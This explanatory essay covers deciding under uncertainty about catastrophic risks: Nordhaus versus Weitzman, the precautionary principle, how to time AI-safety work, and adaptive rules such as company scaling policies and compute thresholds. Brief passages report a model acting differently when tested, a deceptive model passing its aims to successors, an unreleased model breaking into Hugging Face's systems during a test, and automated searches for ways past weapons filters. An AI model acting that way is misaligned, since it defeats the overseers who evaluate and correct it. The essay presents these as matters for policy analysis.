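In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) accepted that extreme outcomes can matter greatly, but rejected the claim that they make ordinary cost-benefit analysis unusable for climate change. Weitzman's theorem assumes that zero consumption is infinitely bad. Nordhaus pointed out that people with such preferences would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how unlikely it was to hit the Earth. In practice, societies accept tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

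Nordhaus also argued that scientists know more than the theorem assumes. They estimate warming from physics as well as from observations, and ice cores covering about 400,000 years suggest that a doubling of carbon dioxide causes at most about 12°C of warming. With that upper limit, the expected loss is no longer infinite. He also objected to how Weitzman combined the 22 studies. If one study has ten observations and another has ten thousand, averaging their extreme estimates gives the weak study as much influence as the strong one. In Nordhaus's example, this makes the margin of error about 18 times too large.

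These objections are good, but climate studies share data and assumptions, so it would also be wrong to combine them as if they were independent. The narrower range that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave in 2021 suggests that Weitzman's estimates were too high. An upper limit of 12°C removes the infinity from the mathematics but still leaves room for a catastrophe.

Nordhaus's evidence from economic history is weaker. He examined falls in output over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and concluded that very large falls were too rare to produce the dismal theorem in a simplified version of the model. Using a typical exponent of 3 for how quickly falls become rarer as they get larger, he calculated that η would have to be at least 4. That threshold appears to be one too high, because the formula uses the exponent for the probability of a particular level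 of consumption, while the estimates are of the exponent for the probability of falling below that level, which is larger by one. The correct threshold would be 3. For the worst disasters in the data it would be about 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, which is not far from Weitzman's value of 2. A country that collapses can also receive help from its neighbours, which would not be possible if the whole world collapsed.

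Nordhaus's most useful objection for policy is that the dismal theorem doesn't include any policies. The size of a possible disaster is a reason to act only if some action would make the disaster less likely or less severe. If nobody could deflect the largest asteroids, they would add a lot to the expected loss but wouldn't affect what a government should do. A carbon tax, in contrast, would reduce the chance of extreme warming.

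Nordhaus suggests a practical test. An engineer deciding how far to build from an earthquake fault can plan for the worst earthquake in a hundred years, then in a thousand, then in ten thousand. If the safe distance stops growing, the analysis has covered the outcomes that matter. If it keeps growing, the decision depends on events nobody knows much about.

Weitzman and Nordhaus ended up closer than their dispute suggests. In a later article, Weitzman (2011) was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details, and Nordhaus agreed that the theorem was a reason to watch for extreme risks. The choice between acting and waiting depends little on whether the expected loss is infinite or only very large, because either makes a late response more harmful.

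### The precautionary principle

Diplomats and lawyers have tried to turn similar ideas into a general rule, the *precautionary principle*. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) trace its appearance in international treaties to the mid-1980s. In the best-known version, from the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that when damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

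This modest version rules out treating an unproven danger as if its probability were zero, which is close to what governments did when they left asbestos on the market. But it doesn't specify how much a government should spend, and because it calls for cost-effective measures, the government still has to compare costs and benefits.

Stronger versions of the precautionary principle forbid a new technology until its supporters show that it is safe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this would often forbid every option, including doing nothing. For example, a regulator that approves a new drug might poison some patients, and one that refuses it might let others die of the disease. A rule against any choice that could cause serious harm would rule out both. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some dangers, such as a nuclear accident,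 and overlook others, such as pollution from coal.

The objection defeats the strong principle as a rule for all risks. It is weaker when the dangers of taking a precaution and of not taking it are very unequal. A ban on making mirror bacteria, for example, creates no danger comparable to the one it prevents. Sunstein also supports a narrower principle for catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability, as long as governments consider what the precautions cost and what new risks they create.

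Advanced AI is a harder case because its benefits and risks may both be large. If restrictions delayed a medical discovery by five years, people would die who might have lived, and those deaths would be as irreversible as any the restrictions prevented. The delay might still be worthwhile if it greatly reduced the chance of a permanent catastrophe. The strong precautionary principle can't settle this because it applies both to restricting AI and to leaving it unrestricted. A government has to estimate how much a particular restriction would delay benefits and reduce risk.

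### When nobody agrees on the probabilities

The calculations so far assume that people agree on the chance of danger and on when an answer will arrive. For a new technology, they often don't. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed a method for such cases, called *robust decision-making*, at RAND, an American research organisation. Analysts test several policies in many possible futures and look for one that performs acceptably in most of them, rather than the best policy for one set of probabilities. They then examine the futures in which it does badly and try to improve it. The US Bureau of Reclamation used the method in a 2012 study of water shortages on the Colorado River.

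To illustrate the idea, the table uses the small model to compare waiting with the reversible precaution, in which the government pays 4 now and 6 later unless researchers show that the technology is safe. Real applications use hundreds or thousands of cases.

| Chance of danger | Chance of a timely answer | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 8.9 | 4.2 |
| 5% | 90% | 4.9 | 1.2 |
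| 20% | 20% | 9.0 | 16.6 |
| 20% | 90% | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 20% | 9.4 | 41.5 |
| 50% | 90% | 7.3 | 11.8 |

The reversible precaution is better in three of the six cases, and waiting is better in the other three. But the precaution is never more than 4.7 worse than waiting, while waiting can be 32 worse than the precaution. This gives someone who can't tell which case is closest to the truth a good reason to act now.

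The method can also show which disagreements affect the decision. If the chance of a timely answer is 20%, acting now is better whenever the chance of danger is above about 11%. If the chance of a timely answer is 90%, the threshold is about 25%. Someone who puts the chance of danger at 30% and someone who puts it at 50% can therefore support the same policy without resolving their disagreement. If their estimates are 5% and 20%, they do need to discuss the difference, unless an answer is very likely to come in time.

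Whoever chooses the cases still has a lot of influence. An analyst who believed the chance of danger was never above 5% would leave out the last four rows, and waiting would then look better every time. Looking only at the largest possible loss also gives a very unlikely case as much weight as a likely one, so a critic could reasonably ask why a 50% chance of danger belongs in the table. Robust decision-making still requires judgments about probability, but people have to agree only on which numbers are plausible, which is often easier than agreeing on exact ones.

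### When only development brings the answer

In all these calculations, researchers learn about the danger whether or not people use the technology. This is sometimes true. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of a forest whose plants might be useful in medicine. Biologists can study the plants without clearing any of the forest, which they call *independent learning*. But an oil company may have to drill a well to find out whether there is oil under the sea, which is *dependent learning*.

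When people can learn only by developing something, the case for at least some development becomes stronger. In the model, full precaution today would then also stop the research. The government would never find out that the technology was safe, so it could never cancel the second payment, and acting now would cost 10 again. The chance of a timely answer needed to justify waiting would fall from 0.82 to 0.59. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* likewise shows that the usual argument for caution can disappear if only an irreversible commitment brings new information, and gives the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

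A government may also be able to permit a small trial and restrict all other use. Suppose that q is 0.6 and that a dangerous technology would do 5 units of harm in a trial. The trial adds an expected cost of 1, but it lets the government cancel the second payment if the technology is safe. The total is about 8.1, compared with 10 for full precaution without a trial and 9.8 for letting everyone use the technology while researchers study it. The trial is the best choice if the harm it could do is below about 13 units.

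This works only if the harm stays inside the trial. If the first experiment could do the full 100 units of harm, the expected loss would rise to about 27, and full precaution would be far better. A new type of solar panel can be tested on a few roofs without endangering anyone else, but a mirror bacterium that escaped from one laboratory might spread around the world, so keeping the experiment small would offer little protection.

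Fisher and Hanemann think people should settle two factual questions before using dependent learning to argue for going ahead. The first is whether development is the only way to get the information. For mirror life it isn't, since the proposed immune tests don't require a living mirror cell. The second is how much development is needed to get it. If a small amount reveals nearly everything, there is no reason to permit more until the results are in. If knowledge grows steadily with development, a larger trial may be worth its risks.

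For advanced AI, some of the learning is clearly dependent, because nobody can test a model before it exists. A developer can still train a model and study it for months before releasing it, which would reveal many of its abilities while few people could misuse it. This mild form of pacing offers less protection against losing control of a system inside the company, and it can't reveal effects that appear only after years of widespread use. Researchers could instead follow a smaller group of users. A study of a few thousand schoolchildren could show how AI affects their learning, but it would show much less about what happens to an economy in which every company uses AI.

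## Which preparations should come early, and which can wait?

Some preparations for a risk lose most of their value if they come too soon, because nobody yet knows what the danger will look like. Others, such as training specialists, are worth more the earlier they start. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate these two kinds of work in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014).

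### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

Ord's main reason for waiting is what he calls *nearsightedness*. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see its form or find a good way to reduce it. Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer, then learn that another risk was more serious or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. They would have achieved more by starting later.

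Ord gives four reasons for starting early:

- **Course setting** means checking that an effort is going in the right direction. If a movement is training specialists in one risk when it needs generalists, it gains more by changing course in its second year than in its twentieth.
- **Self-improvement** is a lasting gain in what a person or organisation can do. Students usually take degrees at the start of their careers because they then have more years in which to use them.
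- **Growth** is work that produces more money or labour later. Ord thinks that an early hour of recruiting could lead to a hundred hours of work by other people.
- **Serial depth** matters when tasks have to follow one another. Builders cannot start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are.

Ord is least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

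He finds it quite plausible that specific research is worth less than a tenth as much now as it would be later, and that early work on growth or direction is worth ten times as much. If both figures are relative to the same later research, an early hour of recruiting is worth more than a hundred early hours of specific research. These are guesses, and the tenfold gain from growth depends heavily on how much time is left.

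| Years until the risk arrives | Yearly growth needed for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|
| 30 | 8% |
| 12 | 21% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 1 | 900% |

Ord expects investments to grow by a few percent a year, and movements by ten percent or more until the people easiest to reach have joined. A tenfold gain is therefore realistic over thirty years but unlikely over five. Growing too fast can also change a movement's values or make it collapse.

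One objection is that early research also teaches people about the subject and attracts them to it. Ord accepts this. Researchers may have to study a risk closely to find out whether it is credible, and a movement that only talks about future research will struggle to keep its members. He replies that such research is still valuable mainly for its effects on course setting and growth. His reply is consistent, but it makes the advice harder to follow. When researchers discover that a model behaves differently during a test, for example, they have done specific research and also shown other people what to work on, and they could hardly have known beforehand which effect would matter more.

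### How the advice looks from 2026

Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He relied on a survey in which the median expert expected an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading researcher by 2050. He therefore recommended spending about a decade, which ended in 2024, mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and doing more specific research in the decades after that.

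He was right about nearsightedness, because much of the safety research that someone might have planned in 2014 would have been for a different kind of machine. Nobody had yet built a large language model like today's. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a summary of an interview, contrasts the older picture of a single program rewriting its own code with today's gradual process, in which thousands of researchers and AI systems improve models together. Earlier theorists also didn't expect models to reason in ordinary language that people can read.

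There is some evidence for growth too. In Forethought's essay *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord recalls that ten years earlier he did not know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field Dafoe was trying to found. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. But Ord picked a success, and he does not count the fields and organisations that failed.

The weak point of Ord's plan was the date it assumed for advanced AI. His median estimate for AI with civilisation-wide effects is now 2038, close to the old survey's 2040. On that estimate his plan was reasonable, and specific research should now be taking over from recruiting. If such AI arrives in 2028 instead, the plan left about four years for specific research, and many of the people recruited over ten years would be ready to start work just before the AI arrived.

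Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, saw even less reason to hurry. He compared work on dangerous AI to work on overpopulation on Mars. *Superintelligence 29*, an online reading-group discussion, quotes him as saying that the danger might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and that he didn't know how to work on it productively. One participant answered that overcrowding on Mars would be easy to see, but that people might not notice when useful work on AI safety became possible, and by then it might be too late.

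### Guarding against an early arrival

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason for early research that Ord had missed and later added to his essay in a note. If AI arrives in 2030, only people working before then can prepare for it, whereas several generations of researchers could prepare for AI that arrives in 2060. Early arrival therefore gets less preparation in total, and each extra year of research on it probably matters more.

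Cotton-Barratt assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the effort. Going from 10 to 20 researcher-years then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, and one more researcher-year is worth ten times as much when the total is 10 as when it is 100. This gives a formula for comparing the two cases:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

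S is the case where human-level AI arrives soon, within twenty years of 2015, and L is the case where it arrives in the fifty years after that. The probability of each case is p, and v is the value of an extra unit of work. To allow for nearsightedness, n is how relevant present work will turn out to be, and r is all the work people will have done by the time human-level AI arrives.

Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave median estimates that the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, and that total work on the late case was ten times as much. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra research on the early case was about three times as valuable as on the late case, even though the early case was much less likely.

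A second model includes only growth. It assumes that an effort 1% larger today stays 1% larger as the field expands. The comparison then depends on how much work each case has already received, and the median estimate was that the late case had received three times as much as the early one. The value of early-case work relative to late-case work is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the late case is about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth lies between the two models.

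The numbers are very uncertain. They come from between five and eight people at one institute. In the first model, the lowest estimates combine to give 0.12 and the highest give 153. Returns may also diminish at a different rate than assumed. Still, the argument shows why an unlikely early arrival can deserve a large share of the work. It has also become more urgent since 2015, when the median estimate implied roughly a one in five chance that AI would arrive within twenty years, given that it arrived within seventy. Ord now gives similar odds for the next five years, though for a somewhat different threshold.

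### Why a single date is a bad basis for planning

*AI timelines* are estimates of how long AI will take to pass some important threshold. Ord's threshold is *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of a civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. His median estimate is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years.

*Broad Timelines* argues that everyone should have a range of roughly this shape. Well-informed people disagree, and anyone with a narrow range has to be confident that most of them are wrong. Forecasters who are famous for an early or late date also tend to have wide ranges themselves. One is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. In early 2026 the peak of his forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work was in 2028, but he saw only a 27% chance that it would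 exist by then. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term:

| Presidential term | Probability of arrival |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

A government that planned only for the most likely term would be wrong about two times in three.

Ord expects ministers to make two mistakes when they hear a forecast like this. Some will pick whichever date suits them, since the experts cannot rule it out. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Others will wait until the experts agree, but the evidence that would settle the date will probably come with the event, when only crude responses are left. In the earlier model of acting and waiting, the chance of a timely answer is therefore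 low.

Forecasts since March have not converged. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares several. A panel of experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms experts in the top 10% at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The State of AI Report predicted artificial general intelligence for 2027 without defining it. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what people are forecasting.

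In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by contrast, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of coding moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected that 2027 would bring AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team in the world, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

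METR's assessment of Anthropic was their most important piece of evidence. They calculated from it that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model, less than three months old, had given that a chance of under 4%. This is a good reason to expect transformative AI sooner, especially since Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasters had underestimated progress over the previous eighteen months. It is also a reason to distrust a narrow range around the new date, because the old range was probably too narrow. Ord's estimate was still 2038 in July, before METR made its assessment.

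### From a range of dates to a portfolio

If people take the whole range seriously, they should divide their work between early and late arrival. An invented example shows how Ord's and Cotton-Barratt's arguments combine. Suppose that people today have B units of labour, and that other people will add F units later if AI arrives late. Let p be the chance that it arrives early, and g the number of units of later work that each unit of present work on the late case produces. For ordinary research g is 1, and for very successful recruiting it might be 10. With Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns, the amount of present labour that should go to the early case is

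a = p(B + F/g)

or all of B if the formula gives more than B. The table uses B = 100.

| Chance of early arrival | Later work by others (F) | Growth factor (g) | Labour for early case | Labour for late case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 1 | 20 | 80 |
| 20% | 400 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 20% | 400 | 3 | 47 | 53 |
| 20% | 400 | 10 | 28 | 72 |
| 50% | 400 | 10 | 70 | 30 |

If nobody will help later, people should divide their labour between the early and late cases in proportion to the probability of each. If many people will help later and present work cannot multiply, everyone today should prepare for early arrival and leave the late case to their successors. If present work succeeds in recruiting more people, most of the labour should go back to the late case. Someone who thinks early arrival has a 50% chance should still put most of the labour into the early case, and would probably also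 expect a smaller g, because there would be less time to grow.

The example treats the two kinds of work as separate, although a trained inspector would be useful on either date. It also ignores how long projects take. Ord estimates about a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so a five-year project has about an 80% chance of finishing in time. It is worth choosing over an immediate project if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good when finished in time. A project that would do ten times as much good is worth choosing unless the chance of finishing too late is above 90%. Even people who expect transformative AI very soon can therefore have reason to support a few long projects, but not those that are only slightly better than a quick alternative.

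Ord thinks that governments prepare too little for the early arrival of advanced AI, while professionals who already work on AI risk may focus on it too much. 80,000 Hours reports that in the interview he recommended specialising. Each person can prepare for one arrival date, as long as they don't all choose the same one. An official who can change a policy this year should do that, and someone who could spend ten years building support for a treaty shouldn't abandon that work because AI might come first.

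The two kinds of project also need different designs. If AI arrives in 2028, most of today's companies and technologies will still matter. By 2035, other companies may be ahead, and American export controls on chips may have pushed China to build a strong chip industry of its own. Ord therefore advises people planning for late arrival to rely less on the details of the present. A rule that names a particular kind of chip helps prepare for the next few years, while well-trained regulators could be useful for decades.

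### Philosophy with a deadline

Some important questions can wait because people who come later will be better at answering them. Nick Bostrom, another Oxford philosopher, argued this in "Philosophy with a deadline", a passage in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental work. Olle Häggström's *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014) quotes the passage at length.

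Bostrom argues that the value of making a discovery lies in having the knowledge sooner. If someone proves a theorem today that others would have proved in six years, the world gains six years of knowing it. A gain of six years is extremely valuable for a vaccine once an epidemic has begun, but worth little for a theorem that nobody uses in that time. Bostrom also thinks a superintelligence would probably answer the old questions of philosophy and mathematics better than people can, so some of the best minds should postpone those questions and work on making sure that humanity has "competent successors". He meant this as advice for a few more people at the margin, and thought it very good that others follow their curiosity.

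Häggström, a mathematician, found the position "wise and balanced" but noticed a puzzle. Two groups announced proofs of the same result, Parisi's conjecture, on the same day. Neither group made the proof arrive any earlier, because the other had one that day too. By Bostrom's measure, each group's work was therefore worthless, even if the two together brought the proof forward by ten years. The puzzle mostly goes away if people judge the work in advance. If each group has an independent 50% chance of success, adding the second raises the chance of a proof from 50% to 75%. For the same reason, paying two teams to work on one urgent safety problem can be sensible.

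A reader of Häggström's post objected that nobody knows when a result will be needed. Google's search engine originally used the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which mathematicians had proved about a century before. The proof could have come fifty years later and still been in time for Google, but not two hundred years later. Häggström answered that researchers still have to choose their problems, using whatever knowledge they have. The objection is strong for pure mathematics, whose uses are hard to predict, but weaker for research on controlling AI, which people clearly need before they build a system they cannot control.

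Bostrom's early priorities, as *Superintelligence 29* summarises them, are close to Ord's. He wanted people to look for *crucial considerations*, ideas that could show an apparently helpful action is harmful, and to build a group of capable people and well-informed donors who could respond to them.

Developments since 2014 support deferring some mathematics more than deferring ethics. An AI system has disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. But AI has improved fastest where answers are easy to check, and nobody can check an answer about the value of future lives the way mathematicians check a proof. So competent successors may arrive later in ethics than in mathematics, and people may find it hard to tell when they have arrived.

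### Decisions that later AI cannot make for us

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) examines a more general case for deferral. Many people who expect superintelligence think that the only problem we need to solve beforehand is *alignment*, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They reason that if alignment fails, the other problems won't matter, and if it succeeds, AI can solve them.

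MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some work can wait. If AI will soon find new drugs much faster than people can, human efforts to find them today help only the patients who need a drug before then. They would also postpone most work on nanotechnology, though they think a few people should learn about it now. But they give several reasons why other preparations cannot wait.

| Reason not to wait | Example |
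|---|---|
| The problem comes before the AI that could solve it | A small group uses moderately advanced AI to seize a country, and then controls the later systems too |
| An early rule sets a precedent | The last major agreement on outer space has lasted nearly sixty years |
| The preparation is slow | Officials need years to learn a subject, and countries need years to negotiate a treaty |
| People will agree only while they don't know who will win | China and the United States promise to share the benefits of superintelligence |
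| Early choices affect the advice that AI will give | Developers decide whether a model flatters politicians or challenges them |

Which preparations should come early depends largely on how fast events move. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. They imagine the last hundred years happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Even with excellent AI advisers, politicians would have a tenth of the time to understand the advice and persuade one another.

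Countries have a reason to agree to share the world's resources before they know who will win. A country that is unsure of winning might prefer a guaranteed 20% of those resources to a 20% chance of all of them, but once it has won, it has no selfish reason to share. For the same reason, the winner would be the country most tempted to break an earlier promise, and it would also have the most power to do so. An early agreement would therefore help only if it could still be enforced afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is incomplete because they assume this when they call the deal binding.

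Choosing the values of an AI system is the hardest decision to defer. People could ask an AI what AI should value and follow its answer, but that answer would already depend on the values its developers gave it. Ord makes the related point in his interview that a deceptive model could pass on its own aims if it helped design its successor. A mistake in one system could then spread to all the later ones. Developers need at least a provisional answer before they hand over much of the research to AI, even if they hope wiser successors will improve on it.

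The difficulty of foreseeing the future still limits how much anyone should decide now. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that people in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the century's main challenges. Likewise, a detailed property law for other star systems would probably be bad if it were written today. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, which would give later people and their AI advisers time to work out the law. The agreement has to come before the first launch, but it has high option value because it leaves nearly everything else undecided.

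Governments could wait to decide whether AI systems have feelings. Nobody knows how to answer that question yet, and philosophers may do better with AI help. But companies have a commercial reason to train models to deny having feelings, whether or not the denial is true. If they all did so, later researchers would lose one possible source of evidence. A government could forbid that training now without taking a position on whether the models have feelings.

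## Can rules be written to change as knowledge arrives?

A government that has to decide early can at least make its decision provisional. *Adaptive regulation* means writing rules that include a procedure for revising them as evidence arrives. The rules specify in advance who will review them and what date or event will prompt the review. In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) contrast this with the common practice of writing a law and leaving it alone for five or ten years, which they think works only in mature industries, where technology changes slowly and predictably.

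### Which delays can adaptive rules shorten?

**Reporting duties** let officials learn of accidents without waiting for a journalist or researcher to discover them, which shortens the recognition stage. Bommasani and colleagues add that regulators don't have to list every possible harm beforehand, which suits a technology whose dangers are partly unknown. But people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as with bad reactions to vaccines. US aviation encourages honesty by letting people report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate aviation.

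**If-then commitments** are promises or rules, fixed in advance, to take a specified measure if a specified sign of danger appears. They shorten the decision stage because the debate about what to do happens before the warning. They can also shorten implementation if people prepare the measure while they wait.

**Delegated powers** let an agency change a rule's details without a new statute. The members of the Montreal Protocol used a similar power to tighten their limits on CFCs. Delegation shortens the decision stage, but not always by much, because a US agency may still need several years to write a rule.

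**Scheduled reviews** shorten recognition by making someone look at the evidence on a fixed date. They don't make anyone act on it.

**Expiry dates** force a decision, because the rule ends unless the legislature renews it. That is useful when the rule is a burdensome experiment but risky when it is a safeguard. In July 2023 the US Congress failed to renew a programme that required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists, and federal inspections under it stopped.

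**Supervised trials**, often called regulatory sandboxes, let a few companies try a product while a regulator watches. The regulator gets evidence before most people use the product and learns how to supervise it, so trials can shorten the delays in both recognition and implementation. They are suitable only if any harm will stay inside the trial.

None of these instruments makes a measure work faster once companies comply. They can only start it earlier.

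### An if-then commitment, step by step

AI companies have made the best-known if-then commitments about advanced AI. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The table shows how its approach to biological weapons worked.

| Part | Anthropic's approach |
|---|---|
| Sign of danger | A model could help people with modest resources and expertise make a weapon |
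| Test | Quick tests of the model's biological knowledge, then slower laboratory studies |
| Measure | Filters on questions and answers, and better protection against theft of the model |
| Who verifies | Mainly Anthropic |
| Inconclusive result | Anthropic introduces the safeguards anyway |

The last row turned out to be the most important. Anthropic (2026) explains in its account of version 3.0 of the policy that its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. The tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic treated the uncertainty as a reason for caution and introduced the safeguards in May 2025.

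Whether that is the right response depends on how burdensome the measure is. Suppose that a dangerous model without safeguards does 100 units of harm, and that safeguards with a burden of 2 units on the same scale would prevent all of it. The safeguards are worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2%, and an inconclusive test will rarely show that it is lower. If the measure is a long pause with a burden of 40 units, the chance must be above 40%. The same inconclusive result can therefore justify safeguards but not a pause, so a commitment should state in advance, for each measure, what an inconclusive test will lead to.

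Verification is a weaker point, because a company that declares a threshold crossed must face the consequences and so has a reason not to declare it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that Anthropic named this as a fault in its old policy. Under the new one, Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. It must have outsiders review a risk report only if the model is extremely capable and the company has redacted significant parts of the published version.

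Outside testers can reduce this conflict of interest. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing the results. But the arrangement is voluntary, and METR's experience at Anthropic showed how much evidence even a cooperative company may keep from the public.

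### How company frameworks have held up

The idea spread quickly. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters against weapons-related requests.

The commitments have been less reliable when keeping them was expensive. Anthropic's original policy implied that the company would pause training or release if it could not keep the risk acceptable, but the company dropped this commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might not be able to achieve some of the security it had envisaged.

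Anthropic changed several other parts of the policy at the same time. It made protection against theft by the most capable states a recommendation for the whole industry. It had also promised that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would make a positive case that it had reduced the risks. It removed that threshold and kept the later one, set at doubled progress. If a model crosses the later threshold, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its published safety plan, which it describes as non-binding.

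Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised a report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund first disliked the revision but came to see it more favourably, because they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep. They also point out that the old promise was less firm than it looked, because since the second version it had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), a post on the critical blog The AI Downside, describes a similar clause in OpenAI's framework.

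Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Anthropic was open about its reasons, but the revision removed much of what makes an if-then commitment useful. The point of deciding in advance is to keep to the decision when that becomes hard. Anthropic's policy held for filters, which the company could sustain, but not for a pause.

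By July 2026 Anthropic had reached version 3.4, its fifth version in under five months. Frequent revision is sensible when models change this fast, but it makes it harder for outsiders to hold a company to any particular version. The non-binding goals have had some effect. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished an automated system for finding ways past its biological-weapons filters almost three months early, though Anthropic graded that result itself.

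In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached "Critical" ability in cyberattacks, the highest level in the company's framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. It also made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable models, which required about 20% more computing. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards before release.

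So a threshold did lead OpenAI to take burdensome action while the evidence was still uncertain. But such a commitment works only if someone is looking for the sign of danger. Another unreleased model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI had not been running the new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

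OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. This may be the kind of learning that adaptive rules are meant to allow, but a company that wanted to escape an inconvenient limit would do the same. Outsiders could tell the difference more easily if companies had to meet the old conditions until an independent body approved the new ones.

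### Compute thresholds

Governments have mostly decided which AI models their rules cover by the amount of computing used to train them. They measure this in floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as multiplications. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order used 10^26, ten times as many, for its main reporting duty. President Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but California and New York adopted the same threshold.

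Training compute has a practical advantage over a test of ability, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. For years it was also a fair guide to what a model could do. But it does not count the extra computing a model uses while working on an answer, which is now an important source of improvement.

Training a model takes far more computation than producing a short answer with it. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU line. Producing one token with the trained model takes about 2 × N operations, so a short answer of 1,000 tokens needs about 2 × 10^14.

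If the model instead writes a million tokens of reasoning before it answers, it uses a thousand times as much computing on the problem. That is still about one 45-millionth of the computing used in training, and none of it counts toward the law's threshold. The user may get a much better answer from a model that remains below the threshold.

California's law does count some computing done after a model's original training. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law's total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer that uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason must therefore count that computing, but not the computing the model later uses to reason for users.

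More efficient training also weakens the thresholds, because dangerous models can fall below them. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, an ability that once took 10^26 operations would take less than 10^25 a little over two years later. The Carnegie Endowment observed in October 2025 that California's threshold would miss the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although US government tests had found them much easier to hijack than similar American models. Meanwhile, cheaper chips will bring more ordinary models above a fixed threshold, so the rules can end up covering harmless ones.

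The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold or add other indicators through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold if it is capable enough. Reuel and Undheim are therefore mistaken when they criticise the threshold as a fixed criterion with no provision for updating it.

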